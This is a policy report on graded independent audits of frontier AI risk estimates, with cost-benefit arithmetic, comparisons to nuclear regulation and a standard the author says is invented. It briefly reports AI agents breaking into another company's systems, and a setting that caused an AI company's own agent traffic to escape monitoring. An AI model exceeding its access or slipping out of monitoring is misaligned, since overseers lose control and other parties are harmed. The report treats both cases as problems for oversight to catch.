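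Thirty days is also too short for some of the most useful tests. Participants in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had eight weeks. Outsiders could list threats, recruit volunteers and write test questions before the model is finished, but they would need the finished model for the trial itself. A developer whose case depends on such a trial would therefore have to wait longer or begin with a limited release.

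There are also few qualified evaluators, which is a good reason to check calculations more thoroughly when an error could do more harm, as engineers do for bridges and shutdown systems. Brundage and colleagues similarly think a less thorough audit may be enough where a mistake would do less harm, and want deeper audits where the stakes are higher or companies have strong incentives to cut corners.

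Someone other than the developer should be able to change the grade, as the approving authority can in British bridge design. A model is harder to grade before anyone has measured its abilities. Warner's bill, for example, defined a frontier model by its abilities, so someone might have to test a model to learn whether the bill required testing. A developer could avoid this problem by treating a new model as dangerous until tests show otherwise.

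### The case for restraint

Opponents of mandatory checks argue that the methods are immature. In older comments to the US agency NTIA, the trade group TechNet called it premature to mandate third-party audits, and the Business Roundtable wanted companies to assess themselves. Those comments covered AI in general, including biased hiring tools. But Ziosi and colleagues also find little consensus on how outsiders should assess frontier AI, what the assessments should cover, or how to act on the results. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, made a related criticism of OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules. It found that the obligations listed in the blueprint are actually steps in a sequence, with prerequisites that the blueprint doesn't state.

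METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI this summer investigating how its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the investigators could not query the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

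This objection is strong against treating one rerun test as proof of safety, but much weaker against reading an argument closely or recounting the entries in a spreadsheet. METR found the missing answer in Anthropic's survey of 16 employees by asking questions, which required no advance in evaluation science.

Access could also expose secrets. Industry critics of a bill in Congress complained of its "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing requirements, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Charnock and colleagues reply that secrets are safest when evaluators examine them inside the company. Remote evaluators need login details that thieves can steal, whereas visitors can work on company computers under supervision and leave their notes behind. Evaluators could also agree not to join a competitor for a year. They might still overhear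 something valuable, but employees hear such things too and may be free to join a competitor immediately.

Working inside the company also helps evaluators find more. During METR's three weeks at Anthropic in March, its researcher found that changing a single setting caused the company to misclassify traffic from its own AI agents, which made that traffic much less likely to be monitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host evaluators and give them access like an employee's.

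While such access is voluntary, a company that lets evaluators in also takes on a legal risk it could avoid by refusing, because it may have to disclose their findings in court. Charnock and colleagues warn that this could discourage the companies most willing to cooperate. It is also an argument for making the checks compulsory for every company.

The most serious argument for restraint is that a weak check can be worse than none, because people may stop worrying. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reported on the auditors promised under the White House accord. Readers could easily take "monitor model safety" to mean that the auditors will test the models, but they may only audit internal controls. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who audits the auditors, though she runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits and would benefit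 from stricter rules.

Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit report state the audit's level and what it left out, and that a new body inspect the auditors. These measures would help people who read the report more than the many who see only that the company passed. A standard would reach more of the second group if it required the one-sentence summary to name the largest unchecked assumption.

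### An illustrative standard

The standard below is invented to show how these ideas could fit together. No law or company uses it, and its numbers are placeholders. Most of its checks become more demanding as the potential consequences become more serious, and the most dangerous cases get a separate assessment.

**Level 1** is an external review with unredacted access. The reviewers read the whole argument, question staff, and list the assumptions the conclusion depends on. They finish before the deployment, whether it is internal or public. The developer can redact secrets but can't veto the review. If the developer withholds something without a good reason, the reviewers count that against the claim, as Brundage and colleagues recommend.

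**Level 2** also requires redoing the calculations from the raw records and rerunning the decisive tests. A test is decisive if a different but plausible result would change the decision. The reviewers choose these tests, because a developer would be tempted to offer the ones most likely to give the same result again. The developer has to keep the exact version of the model that was tested available, even after updating it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) says that replication in general requires this, and that outside reruns stop developers from reporting only their best runs.

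**Level 3** adds an assessment by a separate team using its own threat scenarios and elicitation. The team receives the model, a version without safeguards, and a description of the planned deployment, but not the developer's scenarios, results or verdict. It deposits its estimate for a specified harm with a third party before the two sides see each other's work. The team may revise its estimate afterwards but must also publish the deposited version, so readers can see how much the estimate changed. The Level 1 reviewers can't do this assessment because they have already read the developer's answer.

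Level 3 here is meant to find honest mistakes that the developer and its reviewers might share. It differs from an AAL-3 audit, which gives the auditors deeper access for longer, mainly to rule out concealment.

To choose a level, the developer first asks whether the harm could kill more than 1,000 people. If not, Level 1 is enough. Otherwise, the developer asks three more questions.

| Question | The answer is yes if |
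|---|---|
| Is the margin thin? | The upper bound is more than halfway to the danger threshold |
| Is anything important new? | The developer has trained a new model, or given an old one new tools, users or safeguards |
| Does the case rely on one result? | The conclusion would fail if one study or one safeguard turned out to be wrong |

A model with no yes answers gets Level 1, a model with one gets Level 2, and a model with two or three gets Level 3. The developer proposes the level, and an outside body can raise it. The reviewers have to confirm the margin, and the level goes up if a correction makes the margin thin.

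### A minor update and a new model

Suppose a company retrains part of a model to handle spreadsheets better. The previous version passed a Level 3 check. The harm being assessed is help with a biological weapon, which could kill more than 1,000 people, so the other three questions apply.

With its safeguards off, the updated model completes 2 of 200 dangerous tasks on one attempt each. The threshold is 50 per cent. The top of the 95 per cent interval is about 3.6 per cent. Over five independent attempts at that rate, the chance that at least one works is

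1 − (1 − 0.036)^5 ≈ 0.17

or 17 per cent, still well under halfway to the threshold. Two other tests agree, and the tools, users and filters are the same as before, so the update gets Level 1.

The reviewers mainly have to check whether the update is as minor as the company believes. They read the list of changes and ask what else went into the training. If they learn that the new version can also run programs for hours without supervision, the update moves to Level 2 because that is an important new capability.

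Suppose another company wants to release a new model without special safeguards against biological misuse. Its rule allows this only if the model no more than doubles novices' success rate at a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task. In the one study supporting its case, 40 of 200 people with internet access succeeded, as did 48 of 200 who also had the model. The ratio is 1.2, with a 95 per cent interval from about 0.8 to 1.7. The top of that interval is above 1.5, the halfway point between no help (a ratio of 1) and the threshold (a ratio of 2), so the margin is thin. The case gets Level 3 because of the thin margin, the new model and the reliance on a single result.

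The recomputation shows that 12 people who finished on the last evening were counted as failures because of a time-zone error in the logs. Ten of them had used the model. The corrected counts are 58 and 42, so the ratio is 1.4 and the upper bound is 1.95, barely inside the limit.

A second laboratory then repeats the study, and 60 people succeed with the model and 41 without it. Across both trials, 118 of 400 people succeed with the model and 83 of 400 without it, a ratio of 1.4 with an interval from 1.1 to 1.8. The extra data make it fairly clear that the model helps, but less likely that it doubles people's chances of success.

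The company tested people working alone, but the sealed team thought small groups that divide the work were a more worrying threat. In the team's trial, 12 of 30 groups succeeded with the model, compared with 4 of 30 without it. That is a success ratio of 3.0, with a confidence interval from 1.1 to 8.3. The trial is too small to show whether the model more than doubles a group's chances.

Both results may be correct, because they describe different attackers. The company can't release the model on its original argument. It could run a larger trial with groups, or add safeguards and submit a new argument that depends on them. Those safeguards would then need their own check.

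### When the teams disagree

The two sides should write down what counts as a disagreement before they see each other's results. For a rerun test, the first step is to ask whether chance could explain the gap. If the developer's rate is p₁ from n₁ attempts and the rerun's is p₂ from n₂, a difference larger than

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

would arise by chance only about one time in 20. For scores of 30 and 45 out of 100, that limit is about 13 percentage points, so the 15-point gap needs an explanation. The gap may still not affect the decision if the danger threshold is 80. But scores of 78 and 82 could easily differ by chance, and they fall on opposite sides of it. The rule should therefore cover both unexplained gaps and results that would lead to different decisions.

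It is tempting to settle a dispute about the overall risk by splitting the difference. Suppose that the developer puts the risk at one in a million and the sealed team puts it at one in a thousand. The geometric mean, which Rasmussen's team used for reactor parts, is about one in 32,000. But someone who thinks each side equally likely to be right should calculate

(0.5 × 10^-6) + (0.5 × 10^-3) ≈ 5 × 10^-4

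or about one in 2,000, which is much closer to the higher estimate. Until someone finds out which side is wrong, the higher estimate should therefore govern. The developer could delay the deployment or restrict it to uses that would be acceptable even at that level of risk.

That gives a cautious team a lot of power, and an overcautious one could block a safe model for months. The standard could give the two sides, say, 30 days to go through both arguments and find the step where they disagree. If they can't resolve it, a panel that neither side chose would decide and publish its reasons. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest arbitration, and would let companies correct factual errors without controlling the conclusions. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to take serious unresolved concerns to the company's board or another oversight body, and to the government if that fails.

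A replication team paid by the developer may avoid disagreeing with it. Publishing the team's sealed estimate gives some protection, because a team that lowers its risk estimate from one in a thousand to one in a million after meeting with the developer will have to explain why.

### When a check expires

Brundage and colleagues propose that each audit list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its safety settings, and lapse automatically when one of them changes significantly. They concede that there is no agreement on how large a change should count. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require a new public report for any "new or substantially modified" frontier model, according to Rep. Trahan's office (2026). That wording also leaves open how large a modification must be to count.

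The illustrative standard would cancel only the parts of a check that a change affects.

| Change | What has to be checked again |
|---|---|
| Further training that could add dangerous abilities | Capability tests and human studies |
| New tools, longer unsupervised work or more computing power per answer | Capability tests, with new elicitation |
| A change to the filters or to the list of users exempt from them | Safeguards |
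| A move from internal use to public release | Threat scenarios and safeguards |
| Publication of the model's weights, which lets anyone remove its safeguards | Everything |
| An incident that contradicts an assumption | Every step that relied on the assumption |
| Six months without any of these | Capability tests, because elicitation improves |

Anthropic's contractor traffic is a real example of the third kind. A check that assumed the filters covered that traffic would have become invalid when the company switched them off, even though the model had not changed. Someone therefore has to monitor settings and exemptions as well as model versions, which is one reason Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to work inside companies continuously.

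A standard should require developers to compare each update with the last version that received a full check, because small changes can add up. Suppose a model scores 20 per cent on a test of dangerous capabilities with a threshold of 50 per cent, and each update adds 4 points. No single update looks important next to the version before it, but the eighth takes the score to 52 per cent.

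## What the checks would cost and when they are worth it

A standard like this makes sense only if the harm its checks prevent outweighs their cost. The formula for argument failure can be used to compare the two, although some of its inputs are guesses.

### A rule for buying a check

A check lowers P(¬A), the chance that the argument behind a risk estimate is wrong. P(X|¬A) is the chance of harm if it is wrong. A check is therefore worth buying when

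(fall in P(¬A)) × P(X|¬A) × loss > price + cost of delay

In an earlier example, a second calculation that shared one failure in ten with the first cut the chance of error from 1 per cent to 0.108 per cent. Suppose that a failed argument leads to harm one time in a thousand. If the harm would cost $10 billion, the second calculation is worth

0.00892 × 0.001 × $10 billion ≈ $89,000

| Loss | Value of a second calculation | Value of a third |
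|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $89,000 | $800 |
| $10 trillion | $89 million | $800,000 |

A second calculation that costs $1 million is worth its cost only if the loss would exceed about $112 billion. For a third at the same price, the loss would have to exceed $12 trillion. If the second team uses a different method, and this halves the share of failures common to both calculations, its work is worth another $4.9 million in the bottom row, about six times the value of a third repeat.

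These values are proportional to P(X|¬A), the least certain number in the rule. Someone who estimates it at one in a hundred should pay up to ten times as much.

The rule counts the loss to the whole world, but the developer pays for the check. Suppose a disaster would cost the world $10 trillion and bankrupt a developer worth $100 billion. The second calculation is then worth $89 million to the world but only about $890,000 to the developer's owners. If it costs $5 million, the owners would lose money by paying for it. This is a good economic argument for making some checks compulsory.

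### What the rule leaves out

A check can raise a false alarm. Suppose that outside teams wrongly object to 5 per cent of safe models, and that each objection takes four weeks to clear up while the developer loses $50 million a week in profit. False alarms then cost an average of $10 million per safe model.

The rule also requires a loss in dollars. Many people object to putting a price on deaths, but they can count deaths instead. If the disaster would kill a million people, the second calculation prevents about nine expected deaths, and the third prevents about 0.08. A regulator can then decide whether saving nine people is worth the price of the check. At an illustrative $10 million per death, a million deaths come to $10 trillion, the bottom row of the table. Anyone who thinks human extinction is worse than the sum of the individual deaths should treat a value based on those deaths as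 a minimum.

A check prevents harm only if someone acts on it. If a bad result would stop a release only one time in four, the $89 million falls to about $22 million. METR published its reviews of Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 weeks or months after those models came out, so the reviews could not have changed the decisions to release them. The reviews were valuable because they improved later reports and decisions.

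### What other fields pay

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission bills applicants by the hour. Its *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) sets the rate at $337 an hour, or $154 for companies applying to build advanced reactors. The higher rate is closer to the real cost because the lower one leaves out most of the agency's overheads.

NRC's *Long Mott Generating Station Construction Permit Application Review Schedule* (2025) estimates that the safety and environmental reviews for one planned plant will take 28,500 staff hours and $1.3 million in contractors' work, or about $10.9 million in total at the full 2026 rate. Six reviews of whole reactor designs took between 108,000 and 257,104 hours each, according to the NRC, and the average would cost about $60 million today. The average change to an existing licence took 263 hours, or about $89,000. Under this graded approach,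 the average new design has received nearly 700 times as much review as the average licence change.

NuScale, which designs small reactors, spent over $500 million and two million hours of work preparing its application for design approval. In a 2018 letter, the industry's trade group estimated that the NRC's review would cost $55 million to $65 million, on top of $12 million in earlier fees. The regulator's checking therefore cost at most about 15 per cent as much as the work it checked. The share may be lower for a construction permit. TerraPower spent more than a million staff hours on its application for the Natrium plant, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Full Speed Ahead* (2026), and a review that took as many hours as Long Mott's would equal about 3 per cent of that. These figures cover all of the regulator's reading and questioning as well as any recalculation.

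Since October 2026 the NRC has also capped what it bills applicants. The cap for certifying an entirely new design is $33.6 million, less than the shortest of the six past reviews would cost at the current rate. If a review exceeds the cap for reasons that aren't the applicant's fault, the agency has to finish it without charging more. Some commenters warned that staff would become reluctant to do work that might exceed a cap. The agency disagreed and expects the caps to focus reviewers on the most important safety issues. But a team short of hours could easily decide to skip its own confirmatory calculations.

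In medicine, Prasad and Makary put the cost of a second pivotal trial at tens of millions of dollars. A much lower price can mean that the checker left out part of the work, as when Louis Berger checked the Florida footbridge for $61,000 and never analysed the joints.

### A price for each level

Cost estimates for checking AI models are much rougher. Brundage and colleagues estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that an audit at their first level would cost $300,000 to $600,000, one at the second level $1 million or more, and audits at the two highest levels several million dollars a year.

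Staff costs give another way to estimate the price. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reported that AVERI, a new think tank that promotes audits of AI companies, wanted $13 million to fund 14 staff and operations for two years. That is about $464,000 per person per year, or $9,000 a week. At that rate, METR's 11-week study of the pace of Anthropic's research, which took the equivalent of two and a half staff, would have cost about $250,000.

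Human studies cost more. Suppose volunteers work 20 hours a week for eight weeks at $30 an hour, and that laboratory space, materials and supervision double the cost. Each volunteer then costs $9,600. A study with 150 people, about as many as in the trial by Hong and colleagues, would cost $1.4 million, and one with 400 would cost $3.8 million.

The next table applies these rates to the parts of the illustrative standard. The team sizes, times and computing budgets are assumptions.

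| Part of the check | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Review | 3 to 5 people for 4 to 8 weeks | $0.1 million to $0.4 million |
| Recomputation | 2 to 4 people for 4 to 6 weeks | $0.07 million to $0.2 million |
| Rerunning tests on the model | A fixed budget for staff and computing power | $0.1 million to $0.5 million |
| Separate assessment | 6 to 10 people for 12 to 26 weeks, and $0.2 million to $1 million of computing power | $0.8 million to $3.3 million |
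| Each human study | 150 to 400 volunteers | $1.4 million to $3.8 million |

Adding the parts gives a range for each level. Level 2 includes at most one human study, which repeats the developer's. Level 3 can also include a second study, designed by the separate team.

| Level | Without human studies | With human studies | Highest share of a $1 billion development cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.1 million to $0.4 million | Not needed | 0.04% |
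| 2 | $0.3 million to $1.1 million | $1.7 million to $4.9 million | 0.5% |
| 3 | $1.1 million to $4.4 million | $4.0 million to $12.1 million | 1.2% |

The $1 billion is a round number for comparison. Even if a model cost a tenth as much to develop, the most expensive Level 3 check would add about 12 per cent to that cost, a slightly smaller percentage than NuScale's review added to the cost of its application. So a developer would struggle to argue that it can't afford these checks.

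Some checks are harder to justify on cost. Under the illustrative standard, Level 3 is considered for any harm that could kill more than 1,000 people. At $10 million per death, 1,000 deaths come to $10 billion. For a loss of that size, a second calculation is worth only $89,000 in the first table, which is less than even the cheapest Level 1 review costs. On these assumptions, the most expensive Level 3 check is worth its price only if the harm could kill at least about 140,000 people, as a pandemic that could kill millions easily would. The threshold of 1,000 was a placeholder, and for Level 3 it looks much too low unless P(X|¬A) is well above one in a thousand.

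This comparison assumes that a Level 3 check cuts the chance of argument failure from 1 per cent to 0.108 per cent. Nobody has measured that for an AI risk estimate.

### Delay

Delaying deployment can cost far more than the check itself. If a developer loses $50 million in profit for each week it holds back a model, a ten-week delay costs $500 million, about 40 times the price of the most expensive Level 3 check. In the $10 trillion case, the second calculation is worth $89 million. Subtracting $12 million for the check leaves $77 million, which would justify a delay of only about a week and a half.

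For someone who puts P(X|¬A) at one in a hundred, the same check would instead justify waiting more than 17 weeks. A ten-week delay breaks even when P(X|¬A) is about one in 170. People who disagree about whether to hold back a model may therefore be disagreeing about how dangerous the model would be if the developer's argument were wrong, and they would do better to argue about that directly.

Lost profit is also an imperfect measure of how much a delay harms everyone else. Some of the money goes to competitors, and customers can keep using the previous model. But if the new model would have helped to find a medicine or fix security flaws, the delay harms people in ways that don't appear in the developer's accounts.

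Nuclear safety reviews are far too slow to copy directly for AI models. The NRC accepted TerraPower's application in May 2024 and finished the safety review in December 2025, ahead of schedule, according to the Department of Energy's *NRC Issues Construction Permit for TerraPower’s Natrium Advanced Reactor*. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview about two months after it released Opus 4.6, so a 19-month review of either model would have ended long after the company had moved on to newer models.

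But nuclear companies also do some of the slow work early. TerraPower submitted six white papers and 15 reports on specific technical topics, which its application later referred to. The NRC charges less when it can build on earlier approvals. It caps the charge for certifying a design that refers to an approved one at $16.8 million, half the cap for an entirely new design.

AI developers could similarly have outsiders examine their threat scenarios and study plans once, then use the same ones for several models. Only the work that needs the finished model would have to wait. As with reactors, the drawback is that a mistake in the shared part would affect every model that relied on it.

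Companies sometimes accept a delay. To run more safety tests, OpenAI postponed the release of a model with publicly downloadable weights in July 2025. It released the model in August, after a delay of only a few weeks. OpenAI ran the tests itself, so the case does not show that it would wait for an outsider's verdict.

### Checkers and secrets

Even a developer willing to pay and wait might not find anyone to do the work. Auditing AI takes technical skill and knowledge of how companies govern themselves, and Kahn reported that the few people who have both often get lucrative offers from the companies they would audit.

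Under the assumptions above, a Level 3 check takes roughly 92 to 324 weeks of specialists' time, not counting the reruns and human studies. If six developers each put four models a year through one, the checks would occupy roughly 42 to 150 full-time specialists. AVERI was raising money for 14 staff, and it doesn't plan to sell audits. The NRC has about 1,580 people working directly on its mission, so even 150 specialists would make a small regulator. The difficulty is finding them quickly. Brundage warned in *The Launch of AVERI* that auditors might produce "low-grade audits" to meet unrealistic deadlines and make a profit.

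Having few AI companies and few qualified experts also makes independence harder. Brundage and colleagues explain that auditors in other industries often have to worry about their independence once a single client provides 10 or 15 per cent of their fees. A specialist firm that earned its fees equally from the six companies in the White House accord would get about 17 per cent from each. Many experts own shares in frontier AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, but let other team members keep theirs if they disclose them, because a stricter rule might leave too few people to do the audits.

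AI developers could pay for the checks without choosing who does them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all of its budget, apart from certain excluded activities, from the industry it regulates, but a reactor company can't take its application to a cheaper regulator. A public body could charge AI developers in the same way and assign the checkers. This would be better than letting each developer hire its own, if the body could pay enough to attract good people.

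Free computing power also makes outside reviewers dependent on AI companies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered AVERI free use of their models, according to Brundage. This saves money, but a company can withdraw its offer.

Giving checkers access to the model also creates a security risk. In the worked example, the second calculation lowers the chance of disaster by about nine in a million. If that access raised the chance of an equally bad disaster by more than this, for instance because someone could steal a version of the model without safeguards, the check would do more harm than good. Staying under that limit would be hard if the team needed such a version for months.

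Checkers can reduce the danger by working on the developer's premises or on its computers. Brundage and colleagues describe software that lets outsiders test a model while both sides keep their material private. Anthropic and the British institute have tried it, but only on small systems not in real use. Export controls may also stop foreign nationals from seeing some information, which would further reduce the number of available checkers.

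### What AI makes cheaper

AI can already do some of this work with a fraction of the effort it once took. People spent six years, ending in 2012, producing a computer-checked proof of the odd order theorem, a result in algebra.

AI agents now work much faster. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that dozens of Claude agents produced a computer-checked proof in 11 days, a job people had expected to take years. Feedbagel's *Autoformalization Project Achieves 130,000 Lines of Topology in Two Weeks* describes a smaller project that turned much of a topology textbook into 130,000 lines of checked proofs in two weeks, for about $100 in subscriptions.

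In these projects, AI agents write each step in a formal language, and a separate program checks that each step follows from the earlier ones. The program applies fixed rules, so it doesn't share the agents' habits of reasoning. This makes it a much better check than asking another language model whether the calculation looks right.

Software could check parts of a risk estimate in the same way. A program could confirm that a bound follows from its numbers and assumptions, and AI agents could recount the raw records and rerun the statistics. In the earlier example, the theory, the model and the calculation each had a one in a thousand chance of failing. If P(X|¬A), the chance of the loss when the argument is flawed, is still one in a thousand, removing every calculation error would be worth about $10,000 for a $10 billion loss and $10 million for a $10 trillion one. If an automated recomputation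 costs a few hundred dollars, nearly every serious risk estimate should have one.

A formal check of a risk estimate would not test the theory or the model. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the proof relies on only three standard axioms and has no unproved gaps. A risk estimate has far more assumptions, such as "attackers need help over several weeks", and a program that checks proofs must accept them as given. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* quotes a mathematician with a five-year grant to do the same work, who thought the result showed a lot about what formal checking can do but nothing about mathematics. Similarly, formally checking a risk estimate would reveal nothing new about attackers.

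In the invented trial of novices, automated recomputation would probably have found the two lost rows, but not the overlooked laboratory technicians. Language models can also suggest missing threats, and developers should ask them to, but models from different companies tend to miss the same ones. Automated recomputation is most useful if developers spend the money it saves on people who start from a different list of threats.
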